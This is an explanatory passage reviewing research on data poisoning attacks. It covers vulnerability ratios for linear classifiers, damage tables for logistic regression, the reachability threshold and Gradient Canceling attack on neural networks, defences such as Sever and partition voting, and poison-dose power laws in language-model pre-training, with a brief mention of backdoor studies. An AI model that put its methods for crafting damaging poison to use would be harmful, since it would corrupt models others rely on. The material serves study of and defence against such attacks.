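Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Adult has the highest clean error but suffers little extra damage, while Filtered Enron is almost perfectly classified until someone poisons it. The two ratios do much better. (Suya and colleagues computed them only on examples that the clean model classifies correctly, because Adult's existing mistakes otherwise obscure the pattern.)

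Suya and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing MNIST-1-7. When they let poisoned pixels take values up to ten times the normal maximum, the damage rose steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points, although the clean data and the first ratio stayed the same. When they replaced easy examples with copies of ones near the boundary, the damage rose to 8.1 points, but the replacement changed both ratios. They therefore claim a correlation but not causation. The ratios rank datasets by vulnerability but do not predict the amount of damage.

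The same analysis explains why filtering removes only a small part of the damage. The filters shrink the permitted region but cannot move the two classes further apart. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, and the damage fell from 31.9 to 25.6 points. Better features can separate the classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using the outputs of neural networks, and the damage was smaller when the networks were deeper or had been trained for longer.

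Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proved that, with no filter, the best possible attack never does less damage as the poison fraction grows. Yet several of the attacks on Enron did less damage at higher fractions, so they were not optimal. The diminishing returns in measured curves may therefore come partly from weak attacks, and the true worst-case error may keep rising more steeply.

### Logistic regression at larger budgets

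In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt measured how damage grows beyond 3% poison. They trained on 30% of each of eight small datasets, or about 60 to 1,400 clean examples. The defender has no filter. The attacker chooses the poison's features within the range of the clean data, but the labels are fixed in advance, half of them positive. The table shows the average loss of test accuracy over five random splits, in percentage points.

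| Dataset | ε = 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| fgl (types of glass) | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| OJ (brand choice) | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
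| Smarket (stock index) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The shape of the curve varies by dataset. Leverage falls from 5.2 to 1.3 on Spambase and from 2.6 to 1.4 on Banknote, but rises from 0.3 to 0.5 on Biopsy. On the glass data, damage jumps between 5% and 10%, although those budgets are only 3 and 6 poisoned examples. Smarket shows little damage because the clean model is right only 51% of the time, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

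The plateau on Spambase probably has a similar cause. From 10% poison onwards, the model's predictions have almost no correlation with the true labels, so test error can rise much further only if the model becomes systematically wrong. The attacker's objective, the loss on the clean training data, still rose by about a tenth between 5% and 20% poison.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) reports a related result for regression, where the model predicts a number. An attacker more than doubled the validation error by altering the training data by at most 3% of the magnitude of the response values. The 3% limits the size of the changes, so it is not a poison fraction.

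Moreira Costa and colleagues found their attacks by local search, which can miss stronger attacks. They then tried to compute the true maximum of the training loss with a solver that narrows the gap between the best attack found and an upper bound on all attacks. None of 128 runs closed the gap within an hour. In an earlier paper on regression, *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025), Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could find provably optimal attacks only for toy examples.

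The remaining gap between the best attack found and the upper bound on the loss depends heavily on the dataset. With 5% poison, the bound for Spambase is 6% above the loss from the best attack, so that attack is close to the worst case. For Biopsy, the bound is 62% above it. Both figures are for loss on the clean training data and apply only to attackers who keep to the fixed half-and-half labels.

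## Neural networks: Lu, Kamath and Yu's thresholds, and language-model pre-training

Attacks on linear classifiers exploit the convexity of the loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, and for some years these networks seemed hard to damage. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran several existing attacks at ε = 3% on all ten classes of MNIST. The improved min-max attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.8 points, but that of a small convolutional network (a type that detects local patterns in images) by only 0.06. Label flipping lowered the network's accuracy by 0.01 points, and by only 0.07 when there were as many flipped images as clean ones.

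Their own attack did better. It trains a second network to alter real images while keeping their labels, and it accounts for how the defender's training will respond. At ε = 3%, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the convolutional network on MNIST and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, which are leverages of 0.4 and 1.8. Losses grew much more slowly than ε, reaching 4.8 and 17.2 points at ε = 100%.

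Lu and colleagues also found that, with ε held at 3%, two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew. One had looked effective on 1,000 MNIST digits, but on the full training set it raised the convolutional network's test error by only 0.09 points.

### The reachability threshold

Such low figures could mean that the attacks were weak or that networks are hard to poison. To find out, Lu and colleagues (2023) overwrote the parameters of trained models directly, without poisoned data. Changing the MNIST convolutional network's parameters by half their overall size raised its test error by 24.8 points. The 2022 poison had changed them more, by 74%, and raised the error by only 1.1 points. Much worse models therefore exist close to the clean one, but it was unclear whether training on any poisoned data could produce them.

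Suppose the attacker wants training to produce a particular target model w. Training settles only where the average gradient is zero, since the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and training moves the opposite way. Let g be the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and p that of the poisoned ones. The poison has to cancel the clean data's gradient:

g + εp = 0.

For logistic regression with two classes, an example with margin m under the target model has a loss of log(1 + e^−m). The inner product of its gradient with w is

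−m / (1 + e^m).

To cancel a positive ⟨w, g⟩, the attacker needs this number to be as negative as possible. It cannot go below about −0.28, which it reaches at m ≈ 1.28. An example with a much larger margin hardly affects training because the target model already fits it well, one with a margin near zero contributes little along w, and one that the target model misclassifies contributes with the wrong sign. So ⟨w, p⟩ is at least −0.28, and the gradients can cancel only if

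ε ≥ τ = ⟨w, g⟩ / 0.28.

Here τ is the reachability threshold, the poison fraction below which no poisoned data can make training settle on w. The attacker needs at least 3.6% poison if ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.01, and at least 36% if it is 0.1. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, τ is zero.

For two-class logistic regression with no limit on the features, Lu and colleagues proved that reaching the threshold is also enough. They checked this on four small clusters of points, using target models that got every example wrong. Their attack took accuracy from 100% to 0% once ε reached τ, but not when ε was smaller.

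Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Its loss is ½(y − w·x)², and the inner product of an example's gradient with w is (w·x − y)(w·x), which can be arbitrarily large in either direction. A few extreme points can therefore cancel any clean gradient, so any ε above zero is enough. In a two-dimensional test, the attack always reached its target, but smaller values of ε required poison points further from the clean data.

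### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues used this condition to build an attack called Gradient Canceling. It refines the KKT attack and extends it to neural networks, and its targets are the damaging models found by overwriting parameters. The attack changes the features of the poisoned images but not their labels, so that their gradient cancels the gradient of the clean data as nearly as possible. The defender then trains a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

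In the table, "target damage" is the accuracy lost when the parameters are overwritten directly. The last three columns give the accuracy lost to poisoned data, in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Model and dataset | Clean error | Target damage | τ | ε = 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 7.7% | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
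| Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.0% | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.9% | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 33.4% | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

The low figures from 2022 were therefore largely due to weak attacks. At ε = 3%, leverage on ResNet-18 is 4.6, similar to the best attacks on linear classifiers for IMDB. The first 3 percentage points of poison lower accuracy by 13.7 points, and the next 97 lower it by only another 4.6.

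Part of this flattening comes from the choice of target. An attack that aims for a model with 21.7 points of damage is unlikely to do much more than that, however much poison it uses. Changing the MNIST convolutional network's parameters by their full size, instead of half, produced a target with 86 points of damage. A model that far away has a higher threshold, but an attacker who can add a lot of poison might do better by aiming for it. The curves are therefore lower bounds on the worst case, especially at high poison fractions.

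### What the threshold does not limit

Poisoning can do harm below τ, although the abstract of the 2023 paper describes a "phase transition" there. For ResNet-18, the threshold was 129%, yet 3% poison lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 21.7 for the target model. Training moved far enough toward the target model to cause this loss, though it did not settle there.

The thresholds in the table are also higher than the proven minimum, because Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula, which matched their experiments better. With more than two classes, one poisoned example can contribute more than 0.28, which lowers the minimum by a factor of about 4 for ten classes and about 11 for TinyImageNet. For the ResNet-18 target, the proven minimum is about a third of the clean data, still ten times the 3% dose. This minimum is only a necessary condition for a neural network, because it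 covers only the last layer, and the gradients of all the other layers must also cancel.

Another test halved the target model's parameters. For a linear classifier, this changes its confidence but not its decisions. The threshold for logistic regression fell from 115% to 54%, and the damage at ε = 3% rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points. For the convolutional network, the damage rose from 9.6 to 12.0 points.

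An attacker can bring the threshold as close to zero as they like by dividing a linear model's parameters by a large enough number. If feature values are unlimited, poison can therefore produce any linear decision rule at any ε above zero, provided the attacker accepts a model with very low confidence. However, the poisoned feature values must grow roughly as 1/ε, so any minimum dose for a given amount of damage depends on what limits them, such as a filter or the valid range of a pixel.

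### Valid images and defences

The MNIST figures in the table come from attacks that could use pixel values no real image could have. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments with every poisoned pixel clipped to the range of the clean data. Clipping reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.9 points at ε = 3% and from 23.8 to 13.3 points at ε = 100%, and the damage to logistic regression from 63.8 to 26.8 points at ε = 10%. They report clipped results only for MNIST, so the damage to the two ResNets may also be lower if the attacker must submit valid images.

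They also let the attacker replace random clean images instead of adding to them. This made almost no difference at ε = 3%, perhaps because the attacker did not choose which images to remove.

Sever, a defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019), looks for outliers in the training examples' gradients instead of their features. In these tests, it removed as many examples as the attacker had added. The next table shows the damage to the MNIST convolutional network.

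| ε | Unclipped | Unclipped, with Sever | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 20.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| 100% | 23.8 | 21.1 | 13.3 | 12.5 |

Sever prevents less of the damage when the poison consists of valid images, and it becomes less effective as ε grows. It was still much better than the other two defences in the same comparison, each of which recovered less than 1 point for this network.

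Partition voting, which trains many models on separate parts of the data, was tested at ε = 0.8%. With 1,200 parts, it reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 2.8 to 1.7 points. But it lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, so at this level of poisoning the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. It gave logistic regression a net benefit, preventing 3.6 points of damage while lowering clean accuracy by only 1.0 point.

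### Language-model pre-training

During pre-training, language models learn from text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Much of the research on poisoning this stage concerns backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters more than their fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how poison affects predictions on ordinary text.

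They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poison consisted of short chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a rare character repeated ten times. The reply was either random characters or a French translation of an English document. For each dose, they compared the poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training.

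The outcome is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Halder and colleagues write ε for the poison's share of all tokens, which is λ in the notation used so far. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cλ^a.

The exponent a was near 1 early in training, then fell below 1 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones.

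The exponent a matters most at small doses. Cutting the poison share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth if a = 0.5, to a hundredth if a = 1, and to a thousandth if a = 1.5. When a is below 1, each unit of poison does the most damage at the smallest doses. At the end of training, larger models had a higher a and a higher C. If the fits held over a wide enough range, poisoning would damage larger models more than smaller ones at high doses and less at very low doses.

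### Why a smooth model predicts a square law

An exponent near 1 is higher damage at small doses than a simple argument predicts. Consider a model with one parameter θ whose clean loss is lowest at θ = 0 and rises as ½hθ², where h is the curvature. A small share λ of poison pulls the parameter with a force λs, and the parameter moves until the curvature balances the pull, at about θ = λs/h. The clean loss has then risen by

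½h(λs/h)² = λ²s² / (2h).

Doubling the share of poison quadruples the damage, so a = 2. Halder and colleagues proved this for any number of parameters. Their proof assumes that the losses are smooth, that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, that the test loss has its minimum at the same point, and that the kind of poison stays the same as its share changes.

Real training violates some of these conditions. If training stops before the test loss reaches its minimum, the loss still has a slope at that point, so a small displacement changes the loss in proportion to λ. The experimental design adds another linear effect because a poisoned model and its clean counterpart process the same total number of tokens. The poisoned model therefore sees fewer clean tokens, which would raise its perplexity somewhat even if the poison were harmless filler.

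Heavy-tailed data can produce exponents that are not whole numbers. In such data, very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Halder and colleagues studied a regression problem in which the chance of a value above u falls as u^−q, and the learner clips anything above a cutoff T. A higher cutoff preserves more information from rare clean examples but gives each poisoned example more influence. With plenty of data per parameter, the extra loss is proportional to

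(A·T^−(q−1) + BλT)²,

where A and B are constants. The best cutoff grows as λ^(−1/q), which makes the extra loss proportional to λ^(2−2/q). The exponent is 1 for q = 2 and 1.5 for q = 4, and it approaches 2 as the tail becomes lighter.

If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, the exponent becomes q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. Each parameter then depends on only a few examples, so the poison makes a few parameters badly wrong and leaves most unaffected. Simulations of the regression model agreed with both formulas.

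Extending this model to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts like the cutoff, because a network learns sharply curved directions quickly and flat ones slowly. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found evidence of the many nearly flat directions that this explanation requires. The explanation fits the larger models' exponents between 1 and 2 reasonably well.

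The theory's explanation is less convincing for the smaller models. At a fixed training time, the theory gives a linear term in λ plus a quadratic one, so if both are positive, the fitted exponent must lie between 1 and 2. The theory gives an exponent below 1 only if training time increases as λ falls, but the experiments compared different doses at the same number of tokens. Halder and colleagues also caution that the power law may not extend to arbitrarily small doses.

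The square law also need not hold for a deliberate attack, because the attacker can change the pull s as the dose shrinks. In least-squares regression, the attacker can keep λs constant by moving the poison further out, and the damage then does not fall at all. Gradient Canceling also tailors its poison to each budget. Its damage to ResNet-18 rose by only a fifth between ε = 3% and ε = 10%, whereas a square law would multiply it by 11. The language-model experiments used random text or translations as poison and did not search for the most harmful examples, so the measured power law describes contaminated data better than it describes a worst-case attack.
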